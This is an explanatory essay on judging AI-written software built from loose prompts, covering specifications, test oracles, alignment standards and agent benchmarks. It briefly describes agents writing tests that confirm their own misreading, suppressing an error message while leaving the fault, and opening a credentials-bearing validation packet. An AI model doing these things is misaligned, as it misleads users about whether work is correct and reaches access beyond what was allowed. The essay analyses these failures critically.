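# How to judge AI-written software that nobody specified

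## Loose prompts, specifications and correct software

Software engineers judge a program against a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. If the two disagree, engineers treat the program as wrong. A specification can be a long contract, a page of formulas or a few agreed examples. Much of the software that people now build has none of these. Someone types a few sentences to an AI system, the system writes the program, and nobody writes down anything more exact.

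People who type loose prompts still have an intent, which is everything they want the software to do, including what they did not say. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and proposes that AI should help close it by turning users' wishes into specifications that a computer can check. The gap is as old as programming, but people now accept more code that nobody has inspected.

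### From a prompt to a program

Coding agents write this software. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reads files, writes code, runs it and revises it in a loop. Ordinary software called a harness supplies the model's input and carries out its commands. Given a request, an agent typically searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the result, reads any error messages and tries again until nothing fails. This produces a diff, the set of lines added to and removed from the code. On a shared project, the agent usually submits the diff as a pull request, for review before it joins the main code. The request leaves some details open, and the model often settles them as it works, simply by writing one line instead of another.

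On February 2, 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, named the most casual form of this practice "vibe coding" in a short post that described it as a way to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change without reading the diffs, pasted error messages back in without comment, and let the code grow beyond his usual comprehension. The phrase caught on quickly, and Collins dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025. People soon used it for much less casual ways of working.

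In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied how people who used the label worked. From 35 YouTube and Twitch videos, they chose five, totalling about eight and a half hours, in which programmers talked through their work. The projects ranged from an animated diagram to a job-application site that took payments. The programmers mixed vague directions with detailed technical instructions. They scanned the generated code, tried out the application and sometimes edited by hand, which is much more oversight than Karpathy described. But the sample is tiny, and everyone in it knew how to program, whereas a person who cannot read code can judge only the running application.

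### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured AI's share of all new code. The highest figures come from companies that build the models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines that reach production. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that Google's engineers still have to approve that code.

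Figures for everyone else are lower and harder to compare. The broadest come from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests on the site began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share could be higher. Pull requests can be two lines long or two thousand, so these figures don't measure the share of code that agents write. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) covers a narrower population, a million repositories of critical open-source software. It found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests there in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025.

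The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals in 2025. Their average estimate was that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) cites other surveys that put the proportion of developers who used AI in 2025 at between 83.5% and 90%.

These numbers don't show how much of the code began as a loose request. An engineer at Google, for example, may well give an agent ten pages of careful design. They do show that agents now write so much code that if even a modest fraction of it began as loose requests, the result would be a very large amount of unspecified software.

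### Five contacts and three programs

Suppose a small business owner asks an agent to "remove the duplicate customers from my contact list". The list has five records, each showing the year it was last updated. Here are the records and what three different programs would do to them.

| Record | Name | Address | Updated | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
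| R1 | Ana | ana@x.org | 2024 | keeps | deletes | keeps |
| R2 | Ana | ANA@x.org | 2026 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| R3 | Ben | ben@x.org | 2025 | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| R4 | Ben | ben@x.org | 2026 | deletes | keeps | deletes |
| R5 | Cy | cy@x.org | 2023 | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Program A keeps the first record for each exact address and returns R1, R2, R3 and R5. Ana stays on the list twice because her two addresses differ by a capital letter, and the program keeps Ben's older record instead of his newer one. Program B ignores capitalization and keeps the newest record for each address, so it returns R2, R4 and R5. Program C deletes every record whose exact address repeats, so it removes both of Ben's records and returns R1, R2 and R5.

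All three programs fit the request. Even Program C does, because "remove the duplicates" can mean removing everything that occurs more than once, and someone who distrusts both of Ben's records and plans to re-enter them might want that. Lahiri makes the same point with a list of numbers. Removing the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can give either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and a typical language model writes code for the first without mentioning the second.

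The owner's request is an underspecified prompt, meaning that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it. Even a few open details allow many such programs. Two ways of comparing addresses (exact, or ignoring case) and three rules about what to keep (the first record, the newest, or none) make six programs, and each returns a different list from these five records. The longest list has four records, and the shortest contains only Cy.

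### What "correct" means

Computer scientists usually write a specification as conditions on a function, a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. A precondition must hold when the function starts. For the contact list, a precondition might be that every record has an address, because otherwise a program that compares addresses could mistake two customers with blank addresses for the same person. A postcondition must hold when the function returns, for example that no two records in the returned list have the same address.

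An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. Suppose program A goes through the list one record at a time and copies a record into a new list only if its address is not already there. Then, each time the program moves to the next record, the new list contains no duplicate addresses. This invariant still holds after the last record, which explains why the program meets its postcondition.

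With these pieces the definition of correctness is short. A program *f* is correct with respect to a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q* if, for every input *x*:

*P*(*x*) implies that *f*(*x*) finishes and that *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true.

Theorists call this total correctness. Partial correctness requires only that any answer the program returns be right, not that the program finish.

"Correct" therefore describes a relation between a program and a specification, just as "taller than" describes a relation between two people. Someone might write any of these four postconditions for the contact list. Each also implicitly requires every returned record to come from the original list.

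| Postcondition | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each exact address in the original list has exactly one record in the result | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| The same, ignoring upper and lower case | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| The result contains exactly the records whose exact address occurs once in the original | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| No exact address occurs twice in the result | correct | correct | correct |

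Program A is correct under the first row and incorrect under the second, although its code is the same. If nobody has chosen a row, there is no fixed answer to whether A is correct. (Why the chosen row should determine whether the code is correct is a question for philosophers of computer science.) Having a specification is not enough either. All three programs satisfy the one in the last row, and so does a program that deletes all the owner's contacts.

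Even an underspecified prompt rules out some programs, although this one does not rule out A, B or C. A program that deleted Cy, who duplicates nobody, would be wrong on any sensible reading, and so would one that added a customer who was never on the list.

### The oracle problem

People mostly find out whether software works by testing it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. For example, a tester could give the program the five records and check that Cy is still there. The check depends on a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is right. Here the oracle is the tester's knowledge that Cy appears only once. It could also be a handwritten list of expected records, a formal postcondition or a second program that does the same job.

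Finding the right output for a given input is known as the oracle problem, and it can be hard for two reasons. The first is the labour involved. If the owner has 40,000 contacts and the program returns 36,210, somebody would have to go through the list by hand to check that number, which is the work the program was supposed to save. The second is that the right output may not have been decided. Nobody can work out the expected output for Ana until somebody decides whether ana@x.org and ANA@x.org belong to one customer.

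Some oracles need no specification, but they are weak. A crash is nearly always a fault, so a tester can run a program on thousands of inputs and watch for crashes. Programs A, B and C would all pass. An agent can also write its own tests, but if it wrote program C because it took "remove the duplicates" to mean removing both of Ben's records, its tests are likely to check for that result. The owner would then see every test pass even though the program had lost a customer's records.

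The user's lack of corrections is a subtler stand-in. Anthropic tracks how often sessions with its coding agent succeed by having another Claude model judge whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer may not know what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is good evidence that agents have become much better at loosely described work, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed yet, because an owner who has not noticed that Ben is missing has no reason to correct anything.

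A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, where a test covers one, but it proves only that the program meets a specification. Someone still has to supply that specification and get it right. In Lahiri's view, only the user can judge whether it is right.

### When people wrote the code

Programmers have always worked from vague requests and have often misread them, but the problem was less acute because they had more than the request to go on. A programmer who got the owner's message could ask what the list was for. Failing that, the programmer could guess from knowledge of the business that it was for the monthly newsletter, so nobody should get two copies and the newest record probably had the current details. If Ben rang months later to ask why the newsletter had stopped, someone could ask the programmer what the code was meant to do, and the programmer might remember.

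Lahiri writes that a human developer settles ambiguities through domain knowledge and conversation, while a language model settles them by statistical pattern-matching on its training data. That contrast is too stark for today's agents. An agent can read the rest of the project, where it may find that other programs already ignore case in addresses. It can also ask the user, though it may not always ask when it should.

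The loss of the third safeguard, somebody to question later, may be harder to repair. Burns and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of computing researchers, describe natural language as a "lossy medium" for intent. Unstated constraints disappear without a trace when people put their intent into words and when those words are turned into code. The workshop also found that as developers become less involved in writing code, the reasons for design choices get lost, and later teams struggle to maintain the programs they inherit.

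The volume of code makes this worse. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The changes are also often spread out. Rojas reports that about 87% of the pull requests that agents start on GitHub touch more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. A reviewer with a queue of such changes has little time to wonder about a capital letter in Ana's address. The owner can open a new session and ask an agent why Ben is missing, but unless someone saved the original conversation, the agent will have little besides the code to go on. The code shows that records with repeated addresses get deleted, but not whether anyone wanted that.

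## Which standard the code should be judged by

A postcondition is a statement about inputs and outputs. Many such statements are true of Program A, such as "it returns four of the five records", but nobody would call a program faulty because that statement was false of it. A program is faulty for violating a statement only if somebody has given that statement authority. Turner (2020) explains what giving it authority involves in *Computational Intention*.

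### Theories and specifications

Turner's example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Formally, *z* is the greatest common divisor of *x* and *y* if

*z* ∣ *x* and *z* ∣ *y*, and no *w* > *z* has both *w* ∣ *x* and *w* ∣ *y*,

where the upright bar stands for "divides". In words, *z* divides both numbers and nothing bigger does. By itself this is just mathematics. It mentions no program, so no program can violate it.

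Turner then gives a short program that uses Euclid's method. It divides *x* by *y* and keeps the remainder. While the remainder is not zero, it replaces *x* with *y* and *y* with the remainder, then divides again. Once the remainder is zero, it prints *y*. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so it prints 6.

If somebody decides that the definition should govern the program, the definition becomes a specification, and the program is correct if every number it prints is the greatest common divisor of its inputs. Turner also describes someone who finds the program on a scrap of paper and doesn't know the language. They get it running, try it on various numbers and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. The condition that links the definition to the program is the same in both cases, but in the second the definition is a theory of the program and could be false.

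The difference matters when the definition and the program disagree. They don't disagree in Turner's example, but they do if the second number is zero. By the definition, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 0 is 12, because every number divides zero. The program starts by dividing 12 by 0, and fails. This counts as a mismatch only if the program must also finish, as total correctness requires, because Turner's condition covers only the answers that the program prints. Someone who treats the definition as a specification will fix the program. The person with the scrap of paper will change the definition instead, perhaps to "the greatest common divisor, provided the second number is not zero". Turner uses the term "direction of governance" for what determines which of the two must change.

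Coding agents write many sentences that could be either descriptions of the code or rules for it. For example, an agent that has just finished Program A might add the comment "keeps one contact per address". The agent wrote the comment to fit the code, so the comment is a theory, and anyone who notices Ana's two records could correct it by adding "capital letters count". But if the owner reads the comment and replies "yes, that's the rule I want", the comment becomes a standard for the program, and Program A may have to change.

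On a conventional project, analysts interview the client and build a theory of what the client wants, which they revise until it is stable and the client agrees with it. Then they openly declare it to be the specification. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's phrase to describe this step, in which an empirical claim is "hardened into a rule". When the prompt is loose, nobody declares a specification. The agent forms a theory of what the owner wants and writes code from it, and the owner may never see that theory.

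According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, engineers revise specifications even after adopting them, for instance when meeting them would cost too much or when they turn out to misstate what clients and users intended. So an owner who decides that a sentence governs the program may still have picked the wrong sentence and need to revise it.

Studying the program won't settle which sentence is right. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in *On malfunctioning software* (2014) that software, considered as a design rather than as a copy on one machine, cannot break down the way a worn screwdriver can. In their words, a program that does the wrong thing "works correctly for the unintended design". Program C will delete both of Ben's records just as reliably next year. It is faulty only if somebody wanted a different program, so the verdict depends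 on whose wishes count and which of their wishes we use.

### Five candidates

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks a similar question about AI systems in general and lists six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. There are five main candidate standards for code that nobody specified, and most of them closely resemble an item on that list.

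Testing them requires a few more details about the contact list. The owner sends a monthly newsletter to everyone on the list, and typed the request after noticing that Ben was on it twice. Ana, Ben and Cy all signed up for the newsletter and want it.

The simplest candidate is the wording of the prompt, which everyone can read and which doesn't change after the fact. It also restrains an agent from putting its own judgment above the owner's instructions. If the owner asks it to remove every contact last updated before 2024, it should remove Cy, even if Cy is a good customer. But literal readings go wrong in familiar ways. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI system in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever, collecting points, without finishing the race. In software, an agent asked to "make this error message go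 away" might write a program that hides the message and leaves the fault. In the contact list example, all three programs fit the wording, including the one that loses Ben, so the wording isn't enough to choose between them.

What the owner had in mind is a better standard, and it is the one a competent human listener would use. People use words to convey what they are thinking, so when the words and the thought differ, the thought should take priority. Program C fails by this standard because the owner was picturing a list with one Ben on it, and Program C leaves none.

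Program A is harder to judge because the owner never noticed Ana's two records. It fails if the owner was thinking of a general rule that each customer should appear once, but passes if the owner was thinking only of Ben's two lines. The owner may not be able to say which it was. An intention can also be clear but mistaken. The owner might intend to keep the newest record, unaware that Ben's older one has a note about a refund the business owes him. Program B would then do exactly what the owner intended and lose the note. Gabriel similarly worries that a system may faithfully follow intentions that are irrational, misinformed or aimed at something harmful.

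A third standard is what the owner would accept after seeing the program's behaviour and its consequences. Program A fails, because Ana would still get two newsletters. Program B passes, but would rightly fail if it had destroyed the refund note. The great advantage of this standard is that it covers details nobody had thought about. It also lets people correct their own mistakes. It resembles informed preferences on Gabriel's list, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and had the facts.

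One difficulty is that nobody sees all the consequences, and the approval people give in practice is a poor substitute. Sarkar and Drosos describe a programmer who asked for historical exchange rates and wanted a range of dates, but didn't say so. The model supplied a date picker for a single day, and the programmer accepted it as good enough. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a date range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched one day, probably because of the earlier code.

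Gabriel's deeper objection, which comes from Hume, is that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a bad one. Some customers with two records might have unsubscribed in only one of them. A program that always kept the record without the unsubscribe note would be wrong, even though an unscrupulous owner might be delighted with the larger mailing list.

Once software is in use, other people start to rely on what it does. If Program A had run for a year, the owner's bookkeeper might have worked out that Ana orders for herself from one address and for her firm from the other, and might bill the two records separately. Switching to Program B would then wreck the accounts, even though nobody intended Program A to keep Ana's orders apart. Engineers call this Hyrum's law: with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever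 its makers promised.

But people also get used to faults. If Program C had run for that year, the staff might have learned to re-enter the missing customers by hand each month, without complaint. Gabriel makes this point against revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, because people who have had little come to want little. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since many different aims would explain it equally well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, since they may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". This standard also can't be applied on the day of the first run, when nobody relies on anything yet, and after that it favours whichever program came first.

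The last candidate is the interests of the people the software acts on who had no say in the request, here Ana, Ben and Cy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the general question of whether developers should consider only the user or other people too. The answer matters for Ben, because Program C cuts him off from a newsletter he signed up for. Program A sends Ana an extra copy, which is a nuisance but hardly a reason to call the program unacceptable on her behalf.

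But interests give absurd results when they are the only standard. If the owner used the list to chase unpaid bills, Program C would serve Ben's interests very well. Gabriel notes that I'm not entitled to something just because it is in my interest, and that somebody has to weigh one person's claims against another's. He prefers principles that let users give direction within limits, such as Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. Applied to code, this means we can reject a program because of other people's interests, but we can seldom use those interests to choose one.

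| Standard | Nearest on Gabriel's list | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The words of the prompt | instructions | passes | passes | passes |
| What the owner had in mind | expressed intentions | unclear | passes | fails |
| What the owner would accept on seeing the result | informed preferences | fails | passes | fails |
| What present users rely on | revealed preferences | no verdict yet | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
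| The interests of people who never prompted | interests, values | passes | passes | fails |

The match with Gabriel's list is loose in places. He is mostly concerned with one person and one AI system, so by "interests" he primarily means the user's own.

Informed acceptance is the best standard for judging the code. The prompt and the owner's thoughts at the time are good evidence of what the owner would accept, but it's hard to see why they should count once it's clear that the owner would reject the result. A fully informed owner would see consequences such as those for the bookkeeper's accounts and Ben's missing newsletter. But informed acceptance can't be the whole standard, because in the case of the unsubscribed customers, other people's interests have to take priority over what the owner would accept.

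All five standards apply to the program. A well-known definition from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, applies to the agent instead. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motives rather than knowledge, so an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person liked apples.

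By this definition, an aligned agent could have written Program C if it sincerely believed the owner wanted both of Ben's records gone, but the program would still be bad. Christiano accepts this, and argues that mistakes about what people want are less urgent than bad motives and probably need different remedies. The definition also leaves open which of the five standards to use. Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

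### Wrong programs, wrong specifications and wrong beliefs

The owner wants Ben to get his newsletter, but the program only returns a list. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what software is for, deals with this gap between a program's output and the result its owner wants in the world. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the field's best-known framework in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave writes that the environment "is the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

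Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, *R*, is a condition in the world that the customer wishes to bring about. An environment assertion, *E*, is something true of the world whatever the software does. Zave and Jackson's joint paper calls this domain knowledge. A specification, *S*, describes what should happen at the boundary where the computer meets the world. In the wording that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the joint paper, it must be "directly implementable". The three fit together if

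*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

The symbol ⊢ means "entail". Anyone who knows *E* and *S* can deduce *R* without knowing anything else about the world.

In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift car to rise to a floor and stop there. The software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so Jackson lists some facts about the equipment. When the motor runs upwards, the car rises. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. After the motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches. Given these facts, the specification can simply say that the software should run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then switch it off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high, but the software has still met its specification.

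The contact list works the same way.

- *R*: every customer receives exactly one copy of each newsletter.
- *S*: the program returns exactly one record for each address on the original list, ignoring capital letters.
- *E*: each customer has one address, no two customers share an address, capital letters make no difference to where mail goes, and the mailing service delivers one copy for each record.

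Each customer has exactly one address (*E*). Each address ends up with one record (*S*), and each record results in one copy of the newsletter (*E*). So each customer receives one copy, which is *R*. *S* doesn't determine which of Ben's records to keep, because the newsletter would reach him either way.

Separating the three statements makes it easier to tell whether the program or the specification is wrong. Suppose the owner adopts *S* and the agent delivers Program A. Then the program is wrong, because Ana's address has two records, and the agent should fix the code. If the owner had instead adopted a version of *S* in which capital letters count, Program A would satisfy it and Ana would still get two newsletters. In that case the specification would be wrong, because together with *E* it would no longer entail *R*.

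A false belief about the world is harder to catch. The standard for internet mail allows a server to treat ana@x.org and ANA@x.org as different mailboxes, although hardly any do. If x.org did, and two women called Ana had one each, Program B would satisfy *S*, and so pass every test against it, but leave one of them without a newsletter. Program A, which was faulty under the earlier assumption, would send exactly one copy to each of the four customers.

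*A new way to think about specifications* (Jackson, 2018) gives a fatal example of this kind of mistake, from an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. In simplified form, the requirement was to disable certain braking systems exactly when the plane was in the air. The specification was that the software disable them exactly when the wheels were not turning. The two are equivalent if the wheels turn whenever the plane is on the ground. At Warsaw the runway was wet and the wheels slid instead of turning, so the brakes came on late. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

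The programming pioneer Edsger Dijkstra wanted a specification to act as a firewall between two questions. Michael Jackson (2006) explains in *What can we expect from program verification?* that computer scientists were responsible for correctness, whether the program meets its specification, and engineers were responsible for what Dijkstra called pleasantness, whether anybody would like to have a program that does. When an owner types one sentence to an agent, the agent does both jobs. It decides what would be pleasant and then writes code to match, usually without recording where the first job stopped and the second began.

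### Aims that form along the way

Often there is no *R* to find, or not yet, though the argument so far has assumed that there is. Most of the programmers whom Sarkar and Drosos watched started with goals, and some had detailed plans, but in every video their ideas grew once they saw what the model had produced. One was testing a chat application and realized that it needed a stop button. Another decided to animate a diagram, apparently because the model's code made animation an obvious next step. It would make no sense to fault the first version of the diagram for lacking animation, because that version gave the programmer the idea.

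This is not unique to AI. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur observed that using a program gives people ideas for other things it should do. More radically, he argues that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he calls a theory, rather than the code. (Unlike Turner's theories, Naur's are not sentences that anyone can write down.) Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify its design, and see how to fit in a new demand. Naur thinks no document could contain all this. To fit in a new demand, a programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does, and he argues that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules.

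Naur's best evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group of programmers set out to extend the compiler that a first group had written. They had the full code, extensive documentation and the first group's advice, but they repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted the problem at once. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without that advice, the original structure was still visible in the code but, in Naur's words, "made entirely ineffective by amorphous additions". If Naur is right, a written specification can never be the final standard, because it leaves out part of what the people who made the program knew.

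Two cases, a compiler and a large system for monitoring factories, are little evidence for such a broad claim. Naur also held that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", which is hard to reconcile with agents now routinely extending programs whose authors have left. He conceded that new programmers might form their own theory, but warned that it could differ from the original. That warning matters less for software that came from a loose prompt, because there may never have been an original theory.

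Still, an unfinished intent has some content. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are usually partial, since people commit to an end and fill in the details as they go. The paper distinguishes three ways a request can leave a detail open, and the contact list has all of them. The owner doesn't care what order the records come out in. The owner may already want Ben's newer record kept but not have said so. And the owner has no view about Ana's capital letter, having never thought about it, but isn't indifferent and would form one immediately if shown the two records.

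This last case is the only one with no prior intent, and even there the owner lacks a view on just one detail. So the standard can be a set of acceptable programs instead of a single ideal one. Everything the owner has settled removes some programs from the set, and any program that remains is right.

The six programs combine two ways of comparing addresses with three rules about what to keep. The owner wants Ben to stay on the list, which rules out the two programs that delete every record with a repeated address and leaves four. If the owner then sees Ana's records and decides that they belong to one person, that rules out the two remaining programs that treat capital and lowercase letters as different. The last two programs differ only in whether they keep the first record or the newest. If the owner wants the newest, only Program B is left. If the owner doesn't care, both programs are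 correct, and there is no hidden fact about which one the owner wanted.

Jackson reached a similar view of requirements in his 2006 article, long before coding agents. He writes that a formal statement of what a system should do is "always incomplete". At any moment, people define what the system should do by the features of the current version they approve of and those they object to. His example is a storm-surge barrier that should close only when dangerous tides and weather are on the way. Anyone can state that requirement, but developers might find it impossible to formalize in detail, so they propose a solution, try it out and revise it, perhaps for as long as the barrier stands.

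This works only if somebody knows which of the user's wishes are settled. An agent that mistakes a passing remark for a firm commitment will reject programs the user would have liked. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm ones.

A harder problem is that the acceptable set may depend on the order in which people see things. An owner who sees Program A's output first might notice the two Anas, remember that Ana also runs a firm, and decide to keep both records. If the same owner saw Program B's output first, they would see one Ana and think no more about it. The diagram in Sarkar and Drosos's study is a real case. They suggest that if the model had made different choices, equally satisfactory at the time, the diagram's maker might have improvised different goals. Some verdicts don't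 depend on the order. The owner is unlikely to be glad to lose Cy, whatever they see first. For the rest, what the owner ends up wanting depends partly on what they saw first, and with a loose prompt the agent usually chooses that.

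## How coding agents fill the gaps in a prompt, and when they ask

An owner who types one sentence usually gets back one program, although the sentence allowed many. The agent doesn't normally list the possible programs and compare them. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt, the files the agent has opened and the text so far. The software that runs the model draws one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. So the chance of getting a particular program is a product:

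P(program | prompt, files) = P(token 1 | prompt, files) × P(token 2 | prompt, files, token 1) × …

The owner's intent affects the code only as far as the prompt and files reveal it. The model's training determines the rest. Many models write some reasoning before the code, and an open question may come up there, but that reasoning is produced from the same prompt, files and training.

Python programmers, for example, often remove duplicate records in one of two ways. One is to go through the list and skip any record whose address has already come up, which keeps the first record for each address. The other is to store each record in a dictionary under its address, where later records overwrite earlier ones, which keeps the last. For Ben, the first method keeps R3 and the second keeps R4. Both are ordinary code, and which one the owner gets may depend on the style of the neighbouring files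 or on chance.

Nothing in the finished code shows that this was a guess. Lahiri calls AI-generated code "plausible by construction". In his example about a list of numbers, the model's whole answer is `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number but doesn't show that this was a decision. The token probabilities contain some information about what was uncertain, but users rarely see them, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have given a variable a different name. An agent can list its assumptions in its closing message, but only those it recognized as assumptions.

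### Removing part of the task

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents depend on what people leave out. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing collections, include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which inputs and tools it needs) or the constraints (what it may and may not do) are either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives the file's location but no task.

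The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints. A run succeeded only if the agent did both. They always checked compliance against the constraints in the complete version, even when the agent had never seen them.

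| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked something | Estimated gain in success from answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
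| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

An unclear goal mostly leads to unfinished work. Unclear context also makes agents use more tokens, because they search through possible sources. They used an average of 181,000 tokens when the context was ambiguous, compared with 107,000 when they had full information. Unclear constraints hardly affect completion. With the constraints missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

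The repeated runs suggest that the agents were guessing what an ambiguous goal meant. With the complete version of a task, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 85.0% of tasks, and all three times on 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, those figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. So a system that succeeded at least once usually succeeded every time on the complete version, but usually failed at least one other attempt when the goal was ambiguous.

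How well a system performs with complete instructions is a poor guide to how well it handles gaps. The two GPT models in the study had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest across the incomplete versions.

The gains in the last column are estimates, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. With constraints missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the average on the complete version was 64.8%, so the estimated gain is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2 points. This calculation assumes that the answer would supply everything missing, and it ignores any violation that happened before the question. Even with these favorable assumptions, the gain is small because the agents almost never asked, and it would be large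 if they had asked every time.

### Rules the agent never saw

In some of these cases, it is unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it. One task is to find three slots for a meeting with a customer. The complete version forbids the agent to open certain protected files, and the description of one tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits both the prohibition and the warning. The request also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool now offers "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that opens the packet is doing as it was told, and I suspect most careful human contractors would open it too.

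Huang and colleagues explicitly allowed such encouragement in their instructions to the model that drafted these versions, so it isn't an accident of one task. We can therefore learn very little about the agents' judgment from the zero in the table.

The scoring is also harsh when the prompt leaves out the goal. An agent that knows only where a file is should ask what to do with it, but nobody replies, so a run that ends with this question counts as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that asking can be the right response even though the task stays incomplete.

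Still, the scores are a fair measure of results. If the packet contains credentials that the agent should not have seen, the harm is the same whoever was at fault. To blame the agent, we also need some reason to think it could have done better. Perhaps any competent person would have known the rule, or could have found it by looking around, or at least noticed that something was missing and asked.

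*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on unstated requirements that they could discover by inspecting their environment. Its 205 scenarios involve an assistant on a simulated phone. In one, the user asks the assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share the pair and listen to a podcast. The user doesn't mention that each person would then hear only one stereo channel, or that the phone's sound balance is set far to one side. A good assistant checks the audio settings, switches to mono, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes. In the run printed in the paper, the assistant did all of this. For each scenario, two experts who hadn't written it checked that an agent could discover the hidden requirements and that they reflected common expectations.

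The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, and on average it met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario. When the researchers examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found what it needed, they found that it had often acted without looking. These results don't measure how often assistants fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers threw out any scenario that every leading model passed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. The models date from around the beginning of 2026, and newer ones may do better, although progress among the tested models wasn't steady. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 scored 20.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.7%.

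### Security goes without saying

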